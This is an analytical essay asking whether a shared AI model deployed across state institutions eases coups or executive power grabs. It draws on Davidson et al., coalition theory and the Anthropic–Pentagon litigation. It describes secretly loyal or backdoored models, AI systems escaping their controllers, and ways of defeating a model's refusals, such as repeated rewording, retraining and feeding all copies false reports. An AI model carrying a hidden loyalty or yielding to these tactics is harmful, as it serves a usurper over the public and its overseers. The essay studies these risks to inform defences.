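# Would central control of many copies of one AI model make concentrated political power easier?

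## The claim, and what controlling many copies means

Governments act through large numbers of people, such as clerks who process claims and police officers who make arrests. Any of them can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist. Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text. They can do office work when connected to the right software, and have begun to take on some of these jobs. Copies of one model can run on many computers at once, so the same model may end up working for many offices. Researchers who study the concentration of power ask whether this would let whoever controls the model rule, or seize a government, with the consent of far fewer people than it takes today.

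Suppose a country's interior ministry, national police and tax office all run the same model. The ministry uses it to draft orders and check them against the law, the police use it to read reports and propose whom to investigate, and the tax office uses it to pick which returns to audit. Someone who wants a troublesome newspaper shut needs an order, a search and an audit. With human staff, three sets of people have to go along with this. With a shared model, a single actor might be able to get all three from the model. That actor could be the company that trained it, the firm whose data centres it runs in, a central office that writes instructions for every department, a head of government with authority over all three institutions, or an intruder with stolen passwords. Whether any of them could succeed depends on what they can actually change.

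Governments already buy models in roughly this way. The American developer Anthropic and the federal purchasing agency announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver one family of models, Claude Gov, to all three branches of the US government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic has also said that the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) and other national security agencies use its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A supply agreement doesn't show whether the copies replace anyone, and it is only weak evidence of how much work they do.

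### Weights, copies and versions

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it behaves. They are stored in a file, and copying the file copies the model. Here, a copy means one running instance. Copies of one model share the same weights but may have different instructions, tools and information. For example, the tax office's copies can open tax returns that the police's copies perhaps cannot. The developer is the company or state body that trains the model and can change its weights. The deployer is the institution that puts copies to work and writes their local instructions. The example above has one developer and three deployers.

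Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights somewhat. If the police fine-tune the model on old case files, their version is no longer identical to the tax office's, but it comes from the same parent model and may keep most of its behavior. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) allow for this in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where they suppose that a whole AI workforce could be identical copies or versions of one original with different tuning and instructions. "One model" therefore has to include all the versions derived from the same parent. How much they retain from that parent can be measured.

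Local instructions are text that a copy receives before it starts a job. They specify whom it works for, what it may do, and which rule takes precedence if two conflict. They don't change the weights, but they can make two copies with identical weights behave quite differently. Much of the disagreement over this subject is about whether local instructions can override what the model learned in training.

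### Four means of central control

Central control means that one party can change, instruct or withdraw most or all copies of a model at once. The party can do this in four ways, which differ in speed and in what they can achieve.

Training sets a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to respond in certain ways, such as refusing an unlawful order or accepting a minister's word that the order is lawful. Training is slow and expensive, but every copy of the resulting weights inherits those dispositions, including copies used by institutions that nobody had in mind. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose limits had been chosen for the general public, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the limits malicious or even negligent.

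Changing the copies' standing instructions is quicker than retraining the model. If every department's copies load the same instructions at the start of each job, one edit changes how all of them behave from the next job onwards. Several parties may write parts of these instructions, including the developer, the contractor who builds the model into a larger product, and the deployer.

An update replaces a model's weights, or the filters and monitoring software around them. Updates are how new training reaches copies already in use. A developer that can train copies but not update them can influence them only until delivery.

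Withdrawal is the bluntest of the four. Closing an account or shutting down a data centre stops the copies, but it cannot make them carry out an order, such as raiding a newspaper. It works as a veto, or as a threat against an institution that can no longer do its job without them.

Who holds each of these depends on how the institution gets its model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so others can run and alter it without the developer.

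| Means of control | Rented from the developer | Closed model on the institution's own machines | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Developer until delivery; then the institution, as far as its contract and tools allow fine-tuning | Original developer until publication; then anyone with the weights and enough computing power |
| Standing instructions | Institution writes the local ones; developer can add its own | Institution | Institution |
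| Updates | Developer | Developer makes them; institution decides whether to install them | Institution, from whatever source it likes |
| Access and withdrawal | Developer, and any cloud company in between | Institution can switch copies off; developer can only stop supplying and supporting | Nobody can recall the weights; whoever owns the machines can stop the copies |

Real contracts don't fit neatly into these columns. Claude Gov falls somewhere between the first two, because Anthropic keeps the weights closed but US defence users reach the model through partner companies' platforms. A legal dispute has produced an unusually detailed public account of who can do what with it. In early 2026 the Department of War demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and the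 administration designated the company a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that it kept a back door into deployed systems. In August the District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. The two restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means, and it could not directly see how the department used the model. A monitor on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

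*Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (LLMBase, 2026), a secondary summary of one company filing, reports that updates need approval from both the government and the cloud provider. *Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Pentagon can test models before it deploys them. These claims come from the company's own filings, and as a litigant it has a strong incentive to play down its reach, but the government stopped disputing the central point.

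The remaining means of control is training. In September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one, on a parallel designation under a different statute. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority relied on Anthropic's own admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought it reasonable to fear that the company might alter the design so that the model would not do work the department believed it was entitled to. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request in November. However the case ends, the two courts' accounts of the facts are compatible,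 because a developer can lose every means of control over copies in service and still have decided, before delivery, what those copies are inclined to do.

The table leaves out two things. First, a state can gain the developer's means of control without owning any model weights. The Secretary of War warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel production for national security, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. Second, the word "institution" in the table doesn't specify who is in charge inside the government. If one digital office runs the machines for the ministry, the police and the tax office, then moving from a rented model to an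 open-weight one transfers central control from a company to that office without making the copies any more independent of one another.

### What would count as concentrated political control

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Concentrated political control, then, means that a person or small group can secure the outcomes they favour through the institutions of a state, even when the people and bodies that could ordinarily block them resist. This requires less than Stead and Hobbs's extreme case, in which a small group severely disempowers the majority of people and nobody can contest or reverse the result. It also requires less than the scenario in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers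 advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. The profile notes that a power grab over one government could still fall far short of that.

"Easier" also needs defining. It could mean that an attempt to concentrate power needs fewer willing participants, is less likely to be exposed, or is more likely to succeed once begun. The claim is mainly about the first, and the other two largely follow from it because any participant might talk or back out.

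There are three routes to such control, and they call for different things from the copies.

In a coup, soldiers or other state insiders seize power by force or the threat of force. The plotters need the copies in the armed forces and police to act for them, or simply to do nothing. A coup may be decided within a few hours, so standing instructions or a disposition trained into the model long before would serve the plotters better than retraining.

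In an executive takeover, an elected leader removes the checks on their own office. This can take years, and many of the steps look lawful, such as an audit or a reinterpreted statute. The leader already has authority over the model's deployers and may need the developer only to supply a model that does what its deployer asks.

A company may gain power over a state without using force or breaking the law. 80,000 Hours describes a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and starts to cater to them instead of to its voters, and a company that grows so rich that the state can no longer carry out decisions the company dislikes. Stead and Hobbs add a more direct version, in which a firm controls systems that a government needs to function and uses that control to dictate terms. The natural way for such a firm to apply pressure is to withdraw the systems or hint that it might.

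### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the case for worry runs as follows.

1. Copies of AI models replace people in key institutions, to the point where the people who remain cannot stop a ruler by refusing.
2. The copies share dispositions, so that an order which works on one works on nearly all.
3. One party can set those dispositions, by one or more of the four means, in a way that serves its own bid for power.
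4. No rival (another supplier, a court, a legislature, another branch of the security forces) can notice and stop it in time.

If all four hold, that party can gain concentrated political control with the consent of far fewer people than before.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and its importance depends on the route to power. The second premise is essential for a developer or an intruder, who has to reach many institutions through the model they share. A head of government can manage without it. If the ministry, the police and the tax office run three unrelated models, and each model obeys the head of its own institution, the leader can direct all three through the ordinary chain of command. Shared dispositions can also be a safeguard, because if every copy is disposed to refuse unlawful orders, a ruler meets the same refusal in every office and cannot get around it by hiring someone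 more compliant.

People who hold the opposing view often reject different premises. Some reject the first because they think AI will stay too weak or too unreliable to replace officials. Others can object to the second on the grounds that different models, or differently tuned versions of one model, will not all be fooled by the same order. The third is weaker if copies are deployed separately, because a developer with no access to running copies cannot redirect them, or if models refuse to help with a power grab no matter who asks. The fourth attracts the most objections. 80,000 Hours, which on balance finds the danger serious, lists several: AI that speeds up AI research may do so only weakly, in which case no developer keeps a long lead; existing regulation and institutions may be enough; and people who hold power today, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it if they can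 tell what is going on.

Competition between AI suppliers limits what any one developer can do to a state, but it may also help a ruler find a compliant model. According to an account that the government has not disputed, the Secretary of War told Anthropic at a meeting in February 2026 that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns.

The claim requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each has a 70 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. But they are probably not independent. Davidson and colleagues observe that a single dominant developer would be a single point of failure for the institutions that rely on it, and would leave nobody outside with the skill to audit its models. This makes the second, third and fourth premises more likely to be true together, so 24 per cent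 is too low for a world with one supplier.

### Human and AI seizures of power

A separate worry is that AI systems might take power for themselves. Like a human seizure of power, this would involve very capable systems spread through important institutions and acting in concert. But instead of doing what some person wants, the copies would escape the control of the people who thought they were in charge and pursue goals that nobody intended them to have.

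The difference affects which remedies work. Better techniques for making models follow instructions reduce the second danger, but on their own they make the third premise above more likely to be true. Other remedies help with both dangers. For example, an audit for hidden aims could find a disposition that a developer planted as well as one that arose by accident in training. One danger can also lead to the other. Davidson and colleagues describe a plotter who stages a successful coup with AI systems that only appear loyal and then loses power to them. Fear of that outcome might deter some people from trying, as 80,000 Hours notes, in which case the unreliability of models would provide minor protection.

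Theory and political history can show how far rulers have depended on people who might refuse orders, and what should change if that dependence ends, but not how a model will behave. Experiments can show how alike copies of a model are and whom they obey under test conditions. The record of deployed systems can show who has changed or withdrawn them. Neither the experiments nor the record includes an actual attempt to take over a state.

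## Why one model could remove the need for many cooperators

Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Davidson and colleagues argue in their April 2025 report, published by the research organisation Forethought, that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence, because a ruler could replace all of these people with systems loyal to one person. How much difference that would make depends on why rulers need people, a question political scientists have studied for decades without AI in mind.

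### Whom a ruler needs

In a 2012 book on authoritarian rule, the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that dictators face threats from both the population they rule and the elites who help them rule it. Only a threat of violence can hold a dictator to a bargain with those elites. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models a dictator who can use the office to take power from allies, and allies who try to deter this by threatening a coup. Boix and Svolik (2009) add that politburos, governing councils and legislatures make power sharing more stable, because regular meetings under agreed rules help each side see what the other is doing. But these institutions work only while the allies could credibly rebel. If the balance of power inside the coalition shifts markedly, the ruler abandons these institutions.

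An ally's power to threaten a leader usually comes from the people the ally commands. A general can threaten a president because several thousand soldiers might follow the general. If machines that the president controls directly replace those soldiers, the general may keep a seat on the governing council for a while, but the president no longer has much reason to listen to the general.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) examines how many supporters a leader needs, and describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest set of people whose support keeps the leader in office. In a country with a directly elected president, S is roughly all adults and W is half of them, while in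 a military junta both are far smaller.

The number of supporters a leader needs, W, affects how she spends money. In the theory's example, a leader has $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would give everyone in the country a benefit worth $20. If she needs 10 supporters, she can pay them $100 each, and they prefer the payment. If she needs 100, she can pay them only $10 each, and they prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, both options are worth $20 to each of them. On this theory, a leader who needs many supporters governs better because bribing them all would cost too much.

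The ratio of W to S affects how loyal supporters are. A challenger who takes office may replace the supporters who deserted to help them. In the model, a deserter's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S, so a lower ratio makes deserting riskier and means the leader has to do less to keep each supporter.

### What copies would do to the coalition

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this theory to AI. It points out that the supporters who run a dictator's state and prevent uprisings can also abandon or overthrow the dictator, and that a completely loyal automated army and police force would remove this option.

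Suppose, in the $1,000 example, that copies of a model take over the work of 95 of the 100 supporters, and the remaining five are enough to keep the leader in office. She could pay each of them $100, five times what the public good was worth to each of them, and keep $500 for herself. Everyone else would get nothing. The five would also be more loyal. If the selectorate has 1,000 members and a rival who took over the copies would also need only five supporters, a deserter's chance of a lasting place with the rival falls from one in ten to one in 200.

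This makes the theory look like a very good fit, but applying it takes care. The winning coalition (W) is the group of people who keep a leader in office, which in a democracy means voters. A clerk who processes benefit claims belongs to it only as any voter might. Replacing clerks therefore shrinks W only indirectly, if it lets the leader ignore what voters or allies want, for example by cancelling an election and still having a working government the next morning.

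The clerk matters for a different reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) stresses that officials use discretion and judgment when they apply laws to citizens, and that this keeps even rigid institutions tied to some extent to what people need. On this view, officials matter because of how they do their jobs, even if nobody asks for their political support. Both kinds of dependence would weaken if copies did the work, but a ruler could lose one and keep the other. For example, an autocrat with an automated tax office and a human army still needs the generals' support.

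Automation also makes some new people essential. If copies of one model staff the police, the ruler needs whoever can retrain, instruct or withdraw that model. These people may be few, but they may be harder to replace than any police chief. The ruler therefore depends on fewer people, but each has more leverage until the ruler can control the model without them.

The theory also implies that AI could make human accomplices harder to recruit, an effect that gets less attention. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that newly installed leaders are especially vulnerable because supporters who suspect that the leader is about to drop them will desert. Davidson and colleagues expect that a successful coup leader could replace even close allies with AI. They rightly treat this as a reason for alarm, but it also gives a general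 or minister who sees it coming a good reason not to join. For a plotter who still needs twenty accomplices, the added difficulty of recruiting them might outweigh the reduced need for them.

Many leaders depend on citizens for tax revenue as well as labour. A free press, open government and easy communication help people organise against a leader, but they also make the economy more productive, so leaders who rely on taxes lose revenue if they suppress them. Leaders whose income requires little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, lose much less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders are most likely to stay in power when they have this kind of income and depend on a small coalition. Davidson and colleagues think that taxing AI companies could provide similar income. The comparison seems reasonable, though a company that sells mainly to its own country's citizens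 still needs them to have money to spend.

The statistical support for coalition theory is weaker than its logic. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, show that the technique behind the main tests has omitted variable bias, so effects attributed to coalition size may come from something the analysis left out. They were criticising the claim that coalition size explains most of what democracy does. The narrower idea that rulers have to share power to keep support beyond their inner circle doesn't rest on those tests, and Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) describe it in a review as central to recent research.

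Some scholars think AI will weaken authoritarian rulers. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, because AI agents lack the experience and emotions that lead people to obey or to fear punishment, and so might break the law or undermine the regime. It also predicts that automation will leave such states with many redundant and disaffected citizens. But a ruler doesn't need to frighten a model that training has already made obedient, so the first argument depends on whether training works reliably. Disaffected citizens endanger the regime only if they can still act against it, and the worry about AI is that they would no longer have the power to strike or relatives in the army who would hesitate to shoot at them.

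### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could raise the risk of a coup. For all three, they assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and better than top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

Singular loyalty means that an AI workforce openly puts obedience to one person or a small group above the law or the institution. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, since there would be pressure to make systems follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces. They give three scenarios in which it happens anyway.

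Managers at a company want an AI system to replace senior engineers. They train it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but the managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity too much. The system will now do unethical but legal things, including planting hidden loyalties in the next generation of AI.

Tension with a rival power leads officials to buy military robots that replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. Their makers train them to obey both him and the law but don't make clear which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will in some circumstances obey an illegal order from him that helps a coup.

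In government, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, put presidential directives first, and make only minimal legal checks. Journalists protest and officials resign. The president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

The first two scenarios don't require anyone to plan a coup. The managers want productivity and the military officials want to keep up with a rival, which makes these scenarios easier to believe than a conspiracy. In the third, the danger is public from the start. Judges and legislators, who are still human, would have to allow it, so it first needs a fair amount of the cooperation that it later makes unnecessary. All three scenarios could happen with several different AI models instead of copies of one.

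A shared origin matters more for secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve someone other than whoever it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues compare it to a human spy. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also plant such a loyalty. In their scenario, the executive has the company's internal AI systems build the loyalty into their successors, which pass it on to later models, until ministries and armies are using products that carry it.

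A few compromised systems would then be enough to compromise an entire workforce. The whole workforce could derive from one secretly loyal model, provided the loyalty was designed to survive later tuning and instructions, or it could consist of separate systems designed by the same secretly loyal AI researchers. In the second case, the ministry, the police and the tax office could all be serving the same person even if each had checked that it was using a different model.

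Giving a model a hidden loyalty would not have been easy in 2025. Davidson and colleagues wrote that researchers could already train models to deceive users about their intentions, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover, and required so much technical work that the project would be very difficult to hide inside a company. They expect this to change because better models could hide a loyalty more skilfully, and automated AI research would remove the human colleagues who might have noticed. Better AI should also help auditors find hidden loyalties (experiments have begun to test this), but auditors may have weaker models than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data.

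The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's. The copies work directly for the plotters as strategists, lawyers, propagandists, hackers and weapons designers, so this risk doesn't depend on any institution adopting AI. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large such a staff could be, using a forecast by the research group Epoch that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second of computing power in 2030. That is equivalent to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of capacity. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies.

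The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, since AI may be more efficient than the brain. The estimate also assumes that the company would use all of its chips to run these copies, though it would presumably want some for its customers and for training new models. Still, even the lowest figure is large. A copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee, so a million copies could do the work of roughly five million people. That could be enough to replace a large bureaucracy, if the copies were good enough at the work.

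Access could narrow in several ways. Training costs are rising, a government might merge rival projects for security reasons, and a company that automates its own research might pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. Executives at the leading company might then keep the best systems for themselves. But the report also notes that the number of groups training expensive models had grown since 2020, and that the computing power needed to match a given level of performance was falling about threefold each year. A lead is of little use to a plotter unless it is both large and lasting.

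These risk factors can reinforce one another. AI systems that do research and openly obey a chief executive will plant hidden loyalties if told to, and there may be no human engineer left to object. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI can hide those loyalties from auditors with weaker AI, and a head of state with such access could get advice on how to persuade the military to buy loyal systems. Hidden loyalties can also produce exclusive access, because a compromised model could give full help to the person it secretly serves while underperforming for everyone else.

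Davidson and colleagues illustrate the combination with a fictional American project in 2030. The government puts all frontier AI development under one man, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and on his AI adviser's suggestion he has all future systems built with a hidden loyalty to himself. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this loyalty. The armed forces adopt the systems, and when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, the project's head orders the army's robots to surround the White House. The story depends most on the early decision to centralise development.

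### A hundred agents and one order

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup today needs many willing cooperators, and that this limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. A small calculation shows when replacing many people with one model would remove it and when it would make a coup harder.

Suppose an order succeeds only if at least 60 of 100 agents carry it out, and that each agent complies with probability 0.3. If the agents decide independently, the probability of success is

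$$\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{100-k}\approx 5\times 10^{-10}$$

or about one in two billion. Now suppose the agents are identical copies that all respond in the same way. Either all 100 comply or none do, so the order succeeds with probability 0.3.

If each agent complies with probability 0.7, the result reverses. At least 60 of the independent agents will almost always comply, but there is a 30 per cent chance that all the copies refuse.

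| Chance that one agent complies | Success with 100 independent agents | Success with 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0000000005 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.7 |

Identical copies therefore help a usurper when most agents would refuse the order and hinder one when most would comply. With these numbers, the switch comes when each agent has about a 0.61 chance of complying, just above the share of agents that the order needs. If agents decide independently, the outcome is nearly certain either way, but identical copies all decide the same way, so the outcome is as uncertain as a single agent's decision.

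When one model replaces many officials, its refusal can block an entire operation. This would be most useful against abuses that most officials would go along with, such as harassing an unpopular minority. If 70 out of 100 officials comply, the 30 who refuse may not protect anyone, whereas a model that reliably refuses would stop the abuse. But a large human workforce is already a strong check on orders that most officials would find shocking, and replacing it with one model exposes the country to the risk that the model complies.

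The result depends on how many agents the order needs. In the earlier newspaper example, the ministry, the police and the tax office must all act to shut the paper. If each complies independently with probability 0.7, all three comply about 34 per cent of the time. If they run identical copies, all three comply 70 per cent of the time. When every participant is essential, identical copies always help the usurper, however compliant the participants are.

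Some plots need very few participants. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said it could be enough for 10 per cent of military AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90 per cent were inclined to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. If a plot needed 10 of 100 agents and each had a 30 per cent chance of complying, independent agents would almost certainly supply enough helpers, so identical copies would be the better protection. This holds only if the agents who refuse to help don't resist the plot either. Davidson's plotter also wouldn't rely on chance, because he would have chosen the loyal 10 per cent in advance.

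A single leak may be enough to stop a plot, and identical copies of a model make one less likely. If each of 100 people has an independent one per cent chance of telling a journalist, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. For 100 identical copies, the chance stays at one per cent if they all act alike. Hadshar adds that there may be no good system for AI to report wrongdoing. A usurper who fears exposure more than refusal would therefore usually prefer copies to people.

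### How well the assumptions hold

The figure of one in two billion holds only if people decide independently, and they don't. Davidson, drawing on a study of coups by Naunihal Singh, told AXRP that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so each one acts according to what he expects the others to do. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that all 100 people follow the first few, and that the first few comply with probability 0.3. The order then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Identical copies are still worse, because with them the order succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but that is ten times as often rather than several hundred million times. People also have a reason to leave resistance to others, because those who resist take the risks and everyone shares the benefit.

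A shared model could make people act more alike even where they still make the decisions. Davidson and colleagues describe an army of human soldiers with AI advisers from several suppliers. Most personnel use the same adviser because it is better than the others. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In the calculation, all 100 agents are human, and the plotters have changed what each believes the others will do.

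Copies may act less alike than the calculation assumes. A chance of 0.3 could mean that there is a 30 per cent chance that the model accepts orders of this kind everywhere, in which case either all the copies comply or none do. It could also mean that the model accepts such orders in about 30 per cent of situations, depending on what is in the file, who is asking and what the local instructions say. If those situations vary independently, about 30 of 100 copies comply and the order fails, as it would with people. Real copies probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and only experiments can show where.

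Someone who controls the copies' standing instructions can push them towards acting alike by giving them all the same account of events. Davidson and colleagues note that AI systems will by default have less context than humans and be easier to fool. Police officers who hear that parliament has dissolved itself can call a relative in the capital to check, but a copy may know only what its operators show it. A ruler who gives every copy the same false report therefore removes most of the benefit of putting them in different offices.

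A plotter who sounds out a colonel risks arrest, but one with a private copy of the model can try different arguments on it until one works, then use that argument on all the other copies. If each new wording had a separate 0.3 chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one that worked 97 per cent of the time. The attempts would not really be independent, since a model with a firm disposition to refuse might refuse all ten. Even so, one sufficiently persuasive wording would be enough to overcome the model's veto. Davidson and colleagues imagine a plotter using a great deal of computing power to find a legal loophole that the model accepts but a human officer would dismiss.

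A ruler could also retrain the model. A ruler who expects 30 of 100 human officials to comply with an order has to replace about 30 of the others with reliable loyalists before the order is likely to go through. That takes time, and people notice purges. If the 100 agents are copies of one model, a single round of further training can change them all. Davidson and colleagues observe that technical staff frequently fine-tune models during ordinary research, and that any such process could produce a version that breaks the original rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a regime that stores a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty does not fade.

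Some precautions make retraining harder to hide. Davidson and colleagues recommend recording a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several safe places, so that anyone can later check whether the weights have changed. This can reveal tampering but not prevent it, and it helps only if someone independent is willing to check and able to act on the result.

How long a model's refusal can block a power grab depends on who can retrain the model and how much time they have. In a coup, a refusal that lasts one night may be enough to stop it. But a president who dismantles the courts over five years has time to get the model retrained, buy another or, if the model refuses only unlawful orders, change the law.

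## Why competition and distributed deployment might prevent it

A government can avoid giving all its work to one model by buying from several companies, letting departments run their own copies, keeping its institutions independent of one another, or leaving most decisions to people. Those who doubt that AI will concentrate power usually base their argument on at least one of these arrangements. The arrangements guard against different threats, so one that prevents a company from gaining too much power may do nothing to prevent a president from doing so.

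### Rival suppliers

A state with several good AI suppliers can drop one that tries to dictate terms. The economist Jason Furman has described the leading edge of AI as fiercely competitive, unlike the many industries that have consolidated. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, an essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, quotes him and then argues that this competition may not last.

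Rivals can also inspect one another's products. A ministry that suspects a hidden loyalty in its model could hire a competing developer to look for it. The competitor would have a strong model to search with and a commercial reason to find something.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that as of mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for a couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. 80,000 Hours suggests that the number of leading companies could grow sharply if developers shifted from expensive training to improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task.

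However, an agency that has connected one model to its files and built its routines around it might need months to switch to another supplier's model. That is fast enough to respond to a company that gradually raises its demands, but too slow to stop a coup carried out overnight.

### Copies under local control

An institution that holds its own copy of a model's weights can keep using the model even if the developer stops supporting it. Open-weight models offer the same independence to people outside the state. If open models are good enough, an opposition party or a newspaper could use one to examine the government's claims, and nobody could take it away from them.

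Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, defends a version of this view. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI, and says the opinions are his own. He thinks individuals need broad access to AI tools and control over almost every aspect of them, and that no company or small group of companies should control the basic structure of society. But he doesn't want the most radical decentralisation possible, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands of others would also have the wrong balance of power. He looks to the American founders, who expected people and institutions to seek power and tried to set them against one another.

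Model weights are of little use without computers to run them. 80,000 Hours therefore proposes building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more governments can run powerful models.

Local control doesn't remove dispositions that the developer trained into the model before delivery. If an open-weight model had a hidden loyalty, a hundred towns running it on their own machines would all inherit that loyalty. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) describe a similar weakness in regulation in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that regulators tend to examine particular uses of AI after developers have settled what the system can do and how it works, and give too little attention to who controls those earlier choices.

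Local control also gives a local police chief more freedom. A force that can retrain its own copies of the model can remove any hidden loyalty, but it can also train them not to refuse orders.

### Separate institutions with separate authority

Constitutions already divide power among bodies that can obstruct one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose extending this to AI. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and private enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They call this arrangement polycentric, meaning it has many centres of decision-making.

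If each office buys its model from a different developer, each developer can reach only one office, but a president may still command them all. Giving the offices separate authority limits the president. In the newspaper example, if the tax office answers to an independent board, a president who wants a punitive audit has to persuade the board. But if all three offices share a model, its developer might be able to get the audit without persuading anyone.

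A country that wants protection from both therefore needs both kinds of separation, and the second is much harder to achieve. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals assume a liberal democracy with institutions capable of sharing power. In a state where the courts and the tax office already do what the ruler says, giving them different software would change little.

### Slow adoption

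The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful technologies take a long time to change how people work. They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the legal journal Jotwell, creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms in general adopt the tool. By this account most recent advances in generative AI are inventions, and widespread diffusion is still distant.

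*AI as Normal Technology* describes a future in which people and organisations remain in control, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs. The essay presents this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities. If this is right, officials will keep the power to refuse even as their work changes. For example, a police officer who supervises ten copies can still decline to approve an arrest. Slow adoption would also give legislatures and courts time to set rules before the copies became hard to do without.

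Some institutions have adopted AI quickly. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports from interviews with British officials, advisers and politicians that an act of parliament contains text from a language model. He also describes AI drafting officials' emails, summarising ministers' briefings and writing speeches for the House of Commons. Most of his sources spoke anonymously, and he doesn't measure how much of the government's work AI does. None of these uses removes anyone's power to refuse, since ministers can reject a summary and members of parliament vote on the laws. The reporting is better evidence that AI can spread through a government without the public noticing, which weakens the argument that society will have time to react.

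*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. If that is right, how slowly people adopted those technologies would be a poor guide to what happens once AI systems become much more capable.

AI adoption could also be slow across a country but fast in the institutions a usurper needs. A coup depends on the forces that would carry it out and those that could stop it. An army that feared falling behind a foreign rival might automate in a few years, while hospitals and law firms took decades. The argument that slow adoption would prevent a takeover is therefore stronger for a gradual takeover of the whole state than for a military coup.

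### Three suppliers and one order

Suppose a government uses three suppliers, and someone who wants to seize power asks each supplier's model to help. Each complies with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance of success depends on how many have to comply:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{all three:}&\quad 0.3^3=0.027\\
\text{at least two:}&\quad 3(0.3^2)(0.7)+0.3^3=0.216\\
\text{at least one:}&\quad 1-0.7^3=0.657
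\end{aligned}$$

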